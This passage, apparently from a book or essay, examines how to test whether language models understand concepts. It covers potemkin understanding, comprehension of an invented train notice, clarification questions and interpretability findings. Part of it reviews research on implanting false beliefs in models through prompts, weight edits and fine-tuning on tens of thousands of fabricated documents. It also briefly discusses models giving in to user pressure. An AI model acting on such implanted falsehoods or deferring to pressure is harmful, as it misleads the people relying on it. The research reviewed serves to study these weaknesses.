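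The "potemkin rate" is how often a model failed at one of these after defining the concept correctly.

| Task | Published rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for classifying looks worse than the other two, but only because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it. A model that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get half of them wrong, and they wanted such a model to score 1. One way to read the 0.55 is that if a model always either knew the answer or guessed, it was guessing 55% of the time. (The version in the conference proceedings gives the overall figure as 0.44, but Mancoridis and colleagues list the same results for each model there, and these average 0.55.)

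A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this scaling makes the numbers bigger and harder to interpret. The post halves all three rates to undo the scaling, but only the classifying rate had been doubled, so its corrected figures make the models look better than they were. The models actually got 40% of the generating and editing tasks wrong.

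In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to finish the third line of an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no. It could explain the rhyme scheme and recognize that the two words don't rhyme, but it failed to use both when completing the poem.

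### Letting the model mark its own answers

A model that gets haikus wrong might have a consistent but mistaken idea of what a haiku is, like the person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables. Or it might have no settled idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts. They then showed each model its own answers in a separate conversation and asked whether each was an example of the concept.

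The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which is a score of 0.22 on the doubled scale. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which works through problems step by step before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. These contradictions are hard to fit into the framework, which describes a model's understanding of a concept as one function. A model that writes a slant rhyme and then answers that the words don't form one doesn't seem to have a single interpretation to compare with f\*.

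Their other procedure also uses the model as its own examiner, and it needs no human markers:

1. The model answers a question from a standard benchmark, and the procedure continues only if the answer is correct.
2. It writes five more questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each of these, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle mistake in it.
4. In a separate conversation, it marks the answers. If it fails a supposedly correct answer or passes a supposedly wrong one, that counts as a potemkin.

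About 31% of the marks were incorrect, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. In one example, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer as incorrect.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer misunderstood either when it gave the answer, if the answer was wrong, or when it marked it, if the answer was right. The rate does not count wrong answers that the model accepts.

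This is a good argument that the model made a mistake somewhere, but the mistake need not be about the concept. A model might write itself a question that calls for a long calculation, slip in the arithmetic, and notice the slip when it marks the answer, which we would praise in a student. When it tries to put in a subtle mistake, it may leave the answer correct, and if it then marks the answer as correct, the procedure counts this against it too. The figure is better described as a rate of inconsistency. The blog post also points out that the models that reason step by step contradicted themselves much less over their own examples but did no better on this test, which is hard to explain if both procedures measure misunderstanding.

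### Would people have passed?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They say only that the tasks were not too hard for people, and they list some mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. They chose those mistakes to support this claim, so we can't tell from the list how often people would make mistakes on the tasks.

This matters because the whole framework depends on the claim that people who can define a concept correctly can use it. The objection in the blog post is that students memorise definitions to pass exams without understanding them. Physics teachers have long known this. In 1992 David Hestenes and his colleagues published the Force Concept Inventory, a set of multiple-choice questions in everyday language with common misconceptions among the wrong answers. Many students who could recite Newton's third law, that the forces two things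 exert on each other are equal, still thought that a heavy truck pushes a small car harder than the car pushes the truck, so for them the definition was not a keystone.

The framework allows a keystone to include several questions, and Mancoridis and colleagues tried this. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it answered ten further classification questions correctly. Models met this standard for 19% of the concepts they had defined correctly, and for 40% of those where they had also got four initial classifications right. Mancoridis and colleagues call the gain modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. Someone who gets 85% of such questions right would meet it only about one time in five.

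Some of the tasks were also difficult for reasons that had little to do with the concept. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. To apply this concept, a model had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs so that it contained an exact number of such outcomes, sometimes without repeating any payoff. An economics student might well make a mistake. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a stranger on Reddit shows "naive cynicism". Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of the biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists about 31% of the time when it classified the posts, which may have been unclear.

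None of this explains why GPT-4o ended the line with "soft". The blogger, who is otherwise unimpressed, doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. That is probably right for the easier tasks, but it is a guess, and testing a few dozen volunteers could have settled the question.

### Newer models

The models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates may not describe models in late 2026. However well a machine performs, passing a test designed around human mistakes is weaker evidence about its understanding than about a person's.

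Tests of whether models keep track of what other people believe give an idea of how such failures change over time. In a standard example, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how Tomer Ullman altered such stories in 2023, for instance by making the bag transparent. The person in the story could then see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she believed the label.

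*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that current models handle Ullman's alterations better than GPT-3 did, and that a version of Claude that reasons before answering did significantly better than one that doesn't. Two of the alterations were still particularly hard, and the paper suggests that these are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene.

### Uneven mistakes

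People often argue from mistakes like these that language models don't understand anything. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer discussed arguments from this sort of brittleness in a 2023 review of the debate. A simple version runs as follows:

1. Someone who understands a concept can apply it in new cases, and unimportant changes don't put her off.
2. Language models apply concepts correctly in some cases and fail in others that are no harder.
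3. So when they succeed, it is not because they understand.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the "jagged" abilities of AI systems with human understanding, which he says generally grows smoothly from beginner to expert. Models that can solve research-level mathematics problems have also wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. He leaves open whether understanding has to be human-like.

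One reply is that human understanding is uneven too. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) says that people also base many of their expectations on rough past experience, and that it is odd to ask a model to solve problems that most people couldn't reason through without mistakes. The second point is fair for hard problems, but most people can tell which of two decimals is larger. The physics students are a better example of uneven understanding, because they had passed their exams but were wrong about a car and a truck. If the first premise were true without exception, these students would understand nothing about forces, and that conclusion is too harsh.

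Another reply is that "no harder" means no harder *for us*. Language models receive text in chunks that need not match syllables. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". Asking such a system to count syllables may be a little like asking a woman who has been deaf from birth whether two words rhyme. She could get it wrong and still understand what a rhyme is. Keller and Eisenmann also report a study by Pi and colleagues (2025), which found that many of the mistakes on Ullman's stories disappeared when the story spelled out what followed from the change, such as that the person could see into the bag. This suggests that the models had more trouble working out what the person could see than what the person would believe as a result. But a reader who needs this explained can apply the idea of a belief in fewer situations than one who doesn't, and on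 the ability account she understands it less well.

The reply also doesn't cover every case, since GPT-4o could correctly classify "out" and "soft" as not rhyming. Its error was more like that of someone who writes a line in a hurry and doesn't read it back. This lack of checking may be why models that reason before they answer contradict themselves less.

So the conclusion that models don't understand is too strong. On an ability account, successes count as well as failures, and uneven mistakes show that a model's understanding is partial, as Tom's is. The argument is more convincing as a claim about evidence. People's mistakes are uneven too, but teachers know the usual ones, so they can ask about the truck and the car. Nobody has a list of the usual mistakes for a new language model, so an examiner who has seen it explain a concept perfectly knows less about what it will do next than she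 would with a student.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends asking which tasks a system can perform reliably, rather than whether it thinks like a person or has no understanding at all. An examiner who doesn't know how a model goes wrong can test this by choosing cases at random. A model that failed 5% of the time would answer sixty of them correctly less than once in twenty attempts, so sixty correct answers in a row are good evidence that its failure rate is below 5%. But they are evidence only about the kind of cases she sampled. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that scores 95% on one sample of exam questions will probably score about 95% on another, but this doesn't tell us how well it will do outside the exam.

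## Testing whether AI systems take in new material and repair misunderstandings

An exam tests what a model can do with material it has already learned. If understanding is a capacity to be changed by what one hears or reads, a tester also has to give the model new material and see which of its answers change. And if people establish understanding in conversation, the tester has to see what the model does when it has too little information or has begun with a misunderstanding.

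### Four questions about a train

Suppose a tester makes up a railway, so that no model can have read about it. She tells a model that trains to town leave at 7:40 and 8:05 every morning and take 35 minutes. She asks four questions, then asks them again in a new conversation that also includes the notice "The 7:40 train does not run on Saturdays."

| Question | Without the notice | With the notice |
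|---|---|---|
| Can I be in town by half past eight on Saturday? | yes | no |
| Is the 8:05 the first train on Saturday? | no | yes |
| Can I be in town by half past eight on Sunday? | yes | yes |
| Can I be in town by nine on Saturday? | yes | yes |

The notice affects the answers to only the first two questions, so a model that ignores it gets those wrong. A model that answers no to every question about Saturdays gets the second and fourth wrong, and one that applies the 7:40's cancellation to every day gets the third wrong. None of the questions mentions the 7:40, so repeating the notice won't help the model answer them.

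The tester should also vary the wording. "No 7:40 on Saturdays until further notice" should have the same effect as the original sentence, and so should a German translation. "The 7:40 train does not run late on Saturdays" shares nearly all its words with the original but should change none of the four answers. These variations show whether the system has taken in the information or is only reacting to "7:40", "not" and "Saturdays" appearing together. Guessing at random would get all four answers right one time in sixteen, so the tester needs to repeat the test with a few dozen invented railways.

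She should ask what follows *if the notice is right*, because a model that doubts the notice may have understood it perfectly well.

### For one conversation or for good

Text in a conversation affects a model's answers without changing the billions of numbers that make up the model. Its effect therefore ends with the conversation, unless the product saves a note and inserts it into the next one. Further training does change the numbers, and its effects persist. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) say in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that the field long concentrated on learning during training, and that learning during use now plays a growing part.

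Most accounts of understanding as change don't require the change to last, and they allow that Henry Molaison understood conversations he soon forgot. Peirce's account is harder to satisfy because it requires a change of habit. A model that has read the notice may apply it to every journey the user plans that afternoon, but it loses this tendency when the conversation ends.

Gadamer's account is harder still for a model to satisfy. A model that discusses the *Crito* with one user brings the same assumptions to the next, whatever happened in the first conversation. Culbertson makes a related complaint that language programs ignore why someone is reading. A reader of Freud, for example, may doubt that the unconscious exists. A user can now tell the model about her doubts, and it will adapt its answers. But Culbertson adds that even a program that tailored its readings in this way would not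 be driven by such interests itself, and it is hard to see how further training on Freud would change that.

So change within the conversation is enough to count as understanding a notice. Lasting change matters if the question is whether the model has learned anything from it.

### When the text contradicts what the model learned

Unlike an invented railway, real texts often contradict something the model has learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not*, using 24 false claims, most of which contradicted something the model already knew. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried three ways of getting a model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to adopt each claim.

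The simplest way was to put the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 introductions written by another AI system. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended only indirectly on the claim. For the claim about cakes, these included writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. The model usually used the false temperature, though it resisted claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

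The model often dropped the claim when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had a second model argue with it over four turns. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't make a model genuinely believe what it reads. That seems right, but a test of comprehension isn't meant to measure belief. The traveller understood her friend's lie about the 7:40 without believing it. A model that works out what hotter ovens would do to a maintenance budget has taken in the claim, even if it drops it when challenged.

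Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured something similar in a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They put a single false statement in a labelled slot at the start of the conversation, then asked a related question. For example, they stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. Across 80 such statements, the ordinary model acted on the false statement in 30% of its responses. It did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8% of responses.

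Sutradhar and Roger count a response that names its source as a failure, because they want the model to treat the statement as its own knowledge. But naming the source isn't a failure of comprehension. A sensible traveller who suspected that the notice was out of date would also begin with "According to the information provided". The other 70% of responses are harder to interpret, since the model may have missed the statement or may have understood and rejected it. Asking the model what would follow if the statement were true would help show which happened.

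They then trained the model on documents about other false statements, placing the relevant statement before each document. On simple questions about statements that were not in the training data, the share of responses that adopted the statement without citing it rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 statements, and to 86% after 10,000. The model probably learned to go along with whatever statement appeared in that position. It is unlikely that it couldn't understand "New York City is the capital of Canada" until it trained on the extra documents. How readily a model accepts a text is therefore different from how well it understands it.

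### Editing a single fact

In knowledge editing, researchers change the numbers inside a model that seem to store a particular fact, instead of giving the model a text. AlphaEdit, the method that Slocum and colleagues tried, works on short replacements, such as 350F to 450F in "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F". Such edits last, but it is difficult to get the model to apply the changed fact to what follows from it.

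Slocum and colleagues found that AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief, and that it did poorly on the indirect tasks. Similarly, a clerk might learn to say that the 7:40 doesn't run on Saturdays but keep selling Saturday tickets for it. Rewording each edit many times made no consistent difference.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is meant for swapping one short phrase for another. Each of the 24 claims came with a story several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to cut into single sentences. On its own, a sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the missing context made the edit less precise. So the result is stronger evidence about complicated edits than about simple ones.

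It can also be unclear what else would change when a tester changes one fact. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might be a different length, or something else might keep it the same. A tester who doesn't specify which can't fairly mark answers that depend on it. Slocum and colleagues wrote the long stories partly to settle such questions.

### Forty thousand documents

The third method was to train the model on invented documents. For each claim, an AI system wrote about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other pieces that treated it as true, and the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. The trained models used most of the claims in indirect tasks, much as the prompted model had. But they also kept treating the claims as true when told that they had just learned something false, and in the four-turn debate they often tried to persuade the other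 model.

The exceptions were again claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage. Whether the model "believed" the law depended on the question, so one kind of question is not a reliable test.

Another of their comparisons supports this. Some models learned a claim from 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, and others from 40,000 documents of many kinds. Both groups did about equally well on direct questions, but the models trained on varied documents did much better on indirect ones, so a test with only direct questions would have shown little difference between them.

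Slocum and colleagues also varied the sources given for the claims. Naming well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. A traveller would care whether the railway or a practical joker had put up the notice, and for Habermas, knowing this sort of thing is part of understanding the notice. The models may have known what makes a source reliable, but there is no sign that they used this knowledge while learning.

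Training on the documents alone also affected answers that should have stayed the same. Models sometimes brought up the implanted claim when asked questions only distantly related to it. Adding ordinary web pages reduced this, as did putting a special marker at the start of each invented document. Sutradhar and Roger report that training Qwen3-8B in this way on a single false fact also made it worse at saying whether things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and places the researchers had made up. Of the three methods, lasting change was the most thorough at altering the answers it should, but it also altered some that it shouldn't.

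### Asking which train

A conversational test can start with a remark that leaves something out. The tester tells a model, "The 7:40 doesn't run on Saturdays", without saying whether she means morning or evening. She then asks the model either to plan her Saturday at work or to translate the sentence into German. Only the plan depends on which train she means. Clark and Schaefer's grounding criterion requires only as much evidence of understanding as is needed for the purpose, so a model that follows it will ask about the time before planning, but will translate without asking.

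If the model wrongly guesses that the user means the evening train, she says, "No, I mean the morning one." A good repair corrects everything that depended on the mistake. The model should find her another way to make the morning trip and restore the evening train home, which it had cancelled.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such questions occur in real conversations. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each turn in conversations between people and chatbots, after checking its labels against their own on a small sample. Chatbots asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns, and users did so in about 6% of theirs. Users also asked nearly sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did. But the chatbots often acknowledged requests, for example by repeating part of a request before carrying it out. In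 Sacks's terms, this is closer to claiming understanding than to demonstrating it.

Shaikh and colleagues summarize this result by saying that language models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the users, who have a different role. They also studied conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those human assistants asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns, the same as the chatbots. The tasks differed somewhat, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show that a person in the chatbot's place would have asked more often.

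A better measure would count questions only where one was needed. Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages, for this purpose. Some messages seemed to call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up question, and some for neither. The standard models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and 2% of the rest, because they hardly ever asked anything.

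Some of these messages clearly needed a clarifying question. One reads "I need to remove a heart", and the sender might be a surgeon, a cook or somebody editing a picture. Others, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", have a good general answer. The researchers chose the messages with a program that predicted from the opening message how the user would continue. Its predictions were only moderately better than chance overall (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the researchers kept only messages for which the prediction was correct and confident. A low score on RIFTS shows that a model rarely asks questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model should have asked them.

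### One piece at a time

More serious than a missing question is a wrong start that a model can't get away from. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks in areas such as programming and arithmetic, and cut the instructions into pieces. An AI system playing the user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay is making snowballs:

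1. How long before he's ready for the fight?
2. He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. But 2 melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, 3 hours looks like the answer. The fifth piece means that he loses 8 an hour, for a net gain of only 12, so he needs 5 hours. A model that has already answered 3 has to change its answer.

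The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instructions in pieces than when they received them all at once. The rewording did not cause the drop, because models that received all the pieces together as a list kept about 95% of their original score. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to propose a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their earlier attempts.

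The clearest evidence comes from a version where the user listed all the pieces again in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91% when given only the list, 59% when the pieces arrived one by one, and 77% when the list followed at the end. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14-point gap must be due to the earlier conversation.

This is a failure of repair, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't understand the pieces. Each model attempted every task ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. On the ability account, a model that often succeeds and often fails has an unreliable ability. The simulated user also made repair harder by supplying the next piece without pointing out mistakes, so the models never received a correction like "No, I mean the morning one."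 Nobody gave the same broken-up instructions to people, so there is no human result for comparison.

Newer models do only a little better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, when Laban's team repeated the tests with models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) used the same design to test ten models on multi-step factual questions, letting them search a collection of documents. The average loss was 11.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best-performing model, lost 5.4 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer, but Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, so a language model need not have this weakness.

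Handa and Azad also show that some of the loss has nothing to do with the model's understanding, because rewording a question as conversational clues can make the search program find the wrong documents. With one simple keyword search, rewording alone lowered scores by 11.7 points, before the question was spread over several turns. But when they compared only conversations where the search found every document needed, answers were still 11.6 points worse if the question came in pieces.

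### Giving in

A model that gives the right answer after a tester corrects it may have recognized its mistake or may just have deferred to the tester. If the correction contains the answer, the model can copy it. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested messages that didn't contain the answer, such as asking again, on questions that small open models kept getting wrong. In its preregistered tests, each of these messages corrected fewer than 15% of the wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers probably came from gaps in knowledge, which better understanding would not fill.

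A tester can check for this by also objecting to correct answers. Suppose she corrects 100 wrong answers about the railway and the model changes 90 of them. She then objects just as firmly to 100 right answers, and it changes 80. A model that gave in regardless of who was right would change the same number both times, so only the 10-point difference suggests that this one was comparing her objections with the notice.

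She has to choose her objections carefully. The model should accept her correction at once if she says that she meant the morning train, because she knows what she meant, but it should keep its answer if she says that the notice allows the 7:40 on Saturdays, because anyone can read the notice. In Sutradhar and Roger's test of pressure, the user gives no argument, but says that authoritative references clearly state the opposite and tells the model to correct itself. If the model then stops claiming that New York is in the Himalayas, it has given in to pressure and also corrected an error.

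### Not asking

A model that never asks which train you mean may not have detected the ambiguity, or it may have detected it and answered anyway because of how it was trained. Shaikh and colleagues point out that companies train chatbots mainly to follow instructions, and they mention the criticism that this training favours long answers. They labelled 45% of the chatbots' turns as giving more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% of the human assistants' turns. Some long answers may serve the same purpose as a clarifying question. For example, a chatbot might write one plan for the morning train and another for the evening train, which a user may even prefer because it saves a turn.

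Some evidence suggests that the habit is easy to change. Shaikh and colleagues added an instruction to ask a question whenever their program predicted that one would be needed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, then scored 54% on RIFTS, twice as much as any of the standard models. The model could evidently ask suitable kinds of question, but the program determined when it asked, and knowing when to ask is a large part of noticing that one hasn't understood.

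If a model doesn't ask about the gap, the tester can check whether it noticed by showing it her original message in a new conversation and asking what the message leaves open. If it answers that she might mean the morning or the evening train, it can recognise the ambiguity, and it probably failed to ask out of habit. If it answers that nothing is missing, and does so for many similar messages, she has much better evidence that it doesn't understand them.

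## Evidence from inside AI models

A tester who asks a model what her message leaves open is still judging the model by what it writes. Researchers can also record every number the model computes while it reads the station notice, change some of them, and see what it writes instead, which nobody can do with the traveller's brain.

If understanding is having a mental model, as Queloz and Beckmann hold, testers have to look inside an AI system to find out whether it has one and what that model represents. On the ability account, what is inside the system can give testers a reason to expect it to handle harder tasks than it has so far, just as good steel is a reason to expect a bridge to carry heavier lorries than have yet crossed it. But if the system can handle those tasks, it understands, whatever is inside it.

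### Three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz draw on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained models compute their answers. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own mechanism. The last column of the table applies each tier to the tester's invented railway.

| Tier | Mechanism | On the invented railway |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature, which unites many descriptions of one thing | "The 7:40", "the twenty to eight" and "der Zug um 7.40 Uhr" count as the same train |
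| State of the world | Links between features, which the model learns in training or updates as it reads | The 7:40 goes to town, but not on Saturdays |
| Principled | A circuit, which calculates answers that the model would otherwise have to memorise | Any arrival time is the departure time plus 35 minutes |

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or part of a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space. The further a point lies in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as about that bridge.

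Models seem to need far more features than they have dimensions, and they fit the features in by letting their directions overlap slightly. A standard theorem, the Welch bound, shows that 100 dimensions have room for at most 113 directions that are all within two degrees of being at right angles to one another, so the figure of 100,000 that Beckmann and Queloz repeat is wrong. But 12,000 dimensions have room for billions of directions if the tolerance is five degrees.

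Because of the overlap, no single number in the list stands for the bridge. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a very large set. They then check which texts activate each item.

### Testing a feature

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. One of them seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, and they tested it in three ways:

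- **Does it respond to the bridge?** It became active for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and for pictures.
- **Does it respond most strongly only to the bridge?** It did, though other bridges and San Francisco landmarks might activate it weakly. Without this test, it could have been a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks.
- **Does changing it change the output?** The researchers held its activity at ten times its normal maximum. Claude had previously answered a question about its physical form by saying that it didn't have one. Now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, and described its orange colour and its towers.

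Claude's strange answer in the third test shows that this feature affects what Claude writes. This answers the objection that the feature might only correlate with mentions of the bridge. Any system that predicts text well will contain something that correlates with them, but the system may not use it.

However, setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum shows only that it can push Claude towards the subject of the bridge, not how Claude uses it when answering an ordinary question about San Francisco. Sparse autoencoders, the method used to find features, also sometimes pick up statistical accidents, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders produce features that look interpretable even for a model whose weights are random. So a feature that passes only the first two tests is weak evidence of a concept.

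### A board the model never saw

Some links between features are fixed during training. When the bridge feature is active, for example, learned connections can activate the "in San Francisco" feature and suppress the "Los Angeles" feature. But a model that reads a notice about an invented railway has to form new links as it reads. The best-studied case comes from a board game.

In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change the colour of many discs, so one has to work through the whole game to know who holds a square. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Its predictions were nearly always legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they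 had left out of its training. Such games make up a quarter of all possible games.

The researchers then trained probes, small separate programs that estimate the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The best were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model used it, Li's team changed the internal numbers so that the probe read a disc as the other colour, but left the list of moves unchanged. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could not occur in a real game.

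This is better evidence than the bridge experiment, because the altered model gave the right answers for the altered position instead of just talking about something else. Beckmann and Queloz also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, in a rough copy of the board's grid. This layout resembles Craik's "similar relation-structure", although they haven't shown that the model uses it.

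The probes also show how a tester can miss a representation. Simple probes failed when researchers looked for "black" and "white" discs, but worked almost perfectly when Neel Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. The model represented the board in a way the first researchers hadn't thought of.

### From memorising to calculating

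The best example of principled understanding is a tiny model that Nanda and another group of colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. For instance, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 126 − 113 = 13. They trained it on only some of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest to test it.

The model soon got every training sum right and most of the others wrong, as expected from memorisation. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this shift "grokking". It depended on weight decay, a penalty for large values among the model's internal numbers that works against storing thousands of separate answers.

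The researchers found that the model had learned to add by turning circles:

1. It turns each number *a* into a rotation of *a*/113 of a full circle. It represents the rotation by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two rotations with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Turning 55 steps and then 71 goes once round and 13 steps further, so the circle takes care of the subtraction.
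3. To score a possible answer *c*, it in effect winds the circle back by *c* steps. The closer this comes to the starting point, the higher the score, which is cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

But 14 then scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. The model therefore uses five circles that turn at different speeds and adds up their scores. Suppose they turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast.

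| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score on the first circle | Total for five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

On the first circle alone, 21 scores nearly as high as 13, but the other circles rule it out. Only 13, the correct answer, scores 1 on all five.

Freeborn repeated the experiment with a slightly different model, trained on 60% of the sums. It also memorised first and generalised much later, and its scores showed the regular pattern that such a method would produce. So the result doesn't depend on one particular design.

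Nanda's team also switched off parts of their model at different stages of training. In one test, they disabled everything except the circuit to see how well it worked by itself. They found that it had formed gradually before the jump in accuracy, which came as weight decay removed the memorised answers. So for a while the model contained a general method of addition but still got most new sums wrong.

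An examiner who saw only the answers would have failed the model. An ability theorist could say that memorisation was hiding the ability, as packing hides the fragility of a glass, and that disabling the rest of the model revealed it. But nobody would have known the ability was there without looking inside the model.

It is less clear that the finished circuit *understands* addition. A dial with 113 marks also adds by turning, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the model found the method for itself, but an exact copy of the finished model would surely understand as much as the original without having found anything. The circuit seems to provide a very small part of what we expect from someone who understands addition. It replaces thousands of memorised sums with one procedure, but the model can't explain the procedure or use it for a clock with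 12 hours.

The circuit also can't change after training. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding and contrast it with fluid understanding, which is the ability to find a new principle on the spot. The usual test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Critics have taken language models' difficulties with these puzzles as evidence that the models lack true intelligence. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a procedure fixed in training can still be a form of understanding. A high score also wouldn't show that a model had found each rule with a compact circuit like the one in the addition model.

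### Good mechanisms beside bad ones

Unlike the addition model, which only did addition, large language models do many things at once. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that mostly work side by side, with little central control. For example, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one part of it estimates that the answer is around 92, while another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. This is neither memorisation nor the method taught at school. Freeborn cites a study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues that found a similar "bag of heuristics" in other models, and says that language models are more likely to get arithmetic wrong as the numbers get larger.

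A model with a good mechanism may also rely on worse ones. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of a simple argument, regardless of its subject. Yet models are more likely to accept a valid argument that all apples are fruits than a valid one that some apples are institutions, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are. Psychologists have long known that people have the same bias. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves, when so few squares are empty that simpler rules work nearly as well.

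Finding a good circuit in a model doesn't show that the circuit produced a particular answer. A mixture of mechanisms might explain potemkin understanding, since one mechanism could retrieve the definition of a rhyme scheme while another produced the word "soft".

Beckmann and Queloz see this as a reason to trust models less than people who give equally good answers. They say that people use shortcuts too, but can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases. On the ability account, a mixture is no worse than a single principle if it works equally well on every case. But a set of rough rules usually doesn't, and a tester can't easily guess where it will fail.

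One experiment suggests that the useful mechanisms in a model are at least partly separable from the material it has memorised. Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter to only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. A model may therefore not need to have memorised similar texts to understand a new one.

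### Fractured understanding

Freeborn offers a definition of what he calls *systematic* understanding, which is meant to apply to people and machines alike. A system understands some property of a thing to the extent that:

1. part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the thing;
2. this model tracks the property systematically, without memorising it;
3. stable "bridge principles" connect parts of the model with parts of the thing;
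4. the system can use the model to work out, at least roughly, what the property is.

Bridge principles can be very simple. In the addition model, they include the convention about which output stands for which number. Freeborn counts such conventions as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance and operate automatically, so that an observer can't supply the missing understanding afterwards.

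He thinks Othello-GPT and the addition model both understand something by this definition. But he also proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, that such AI systems often understand only in fragments that fit together poorly. Training rewards a system for making few errors, and a patchwork of local rules is often easier to find than one general principle.

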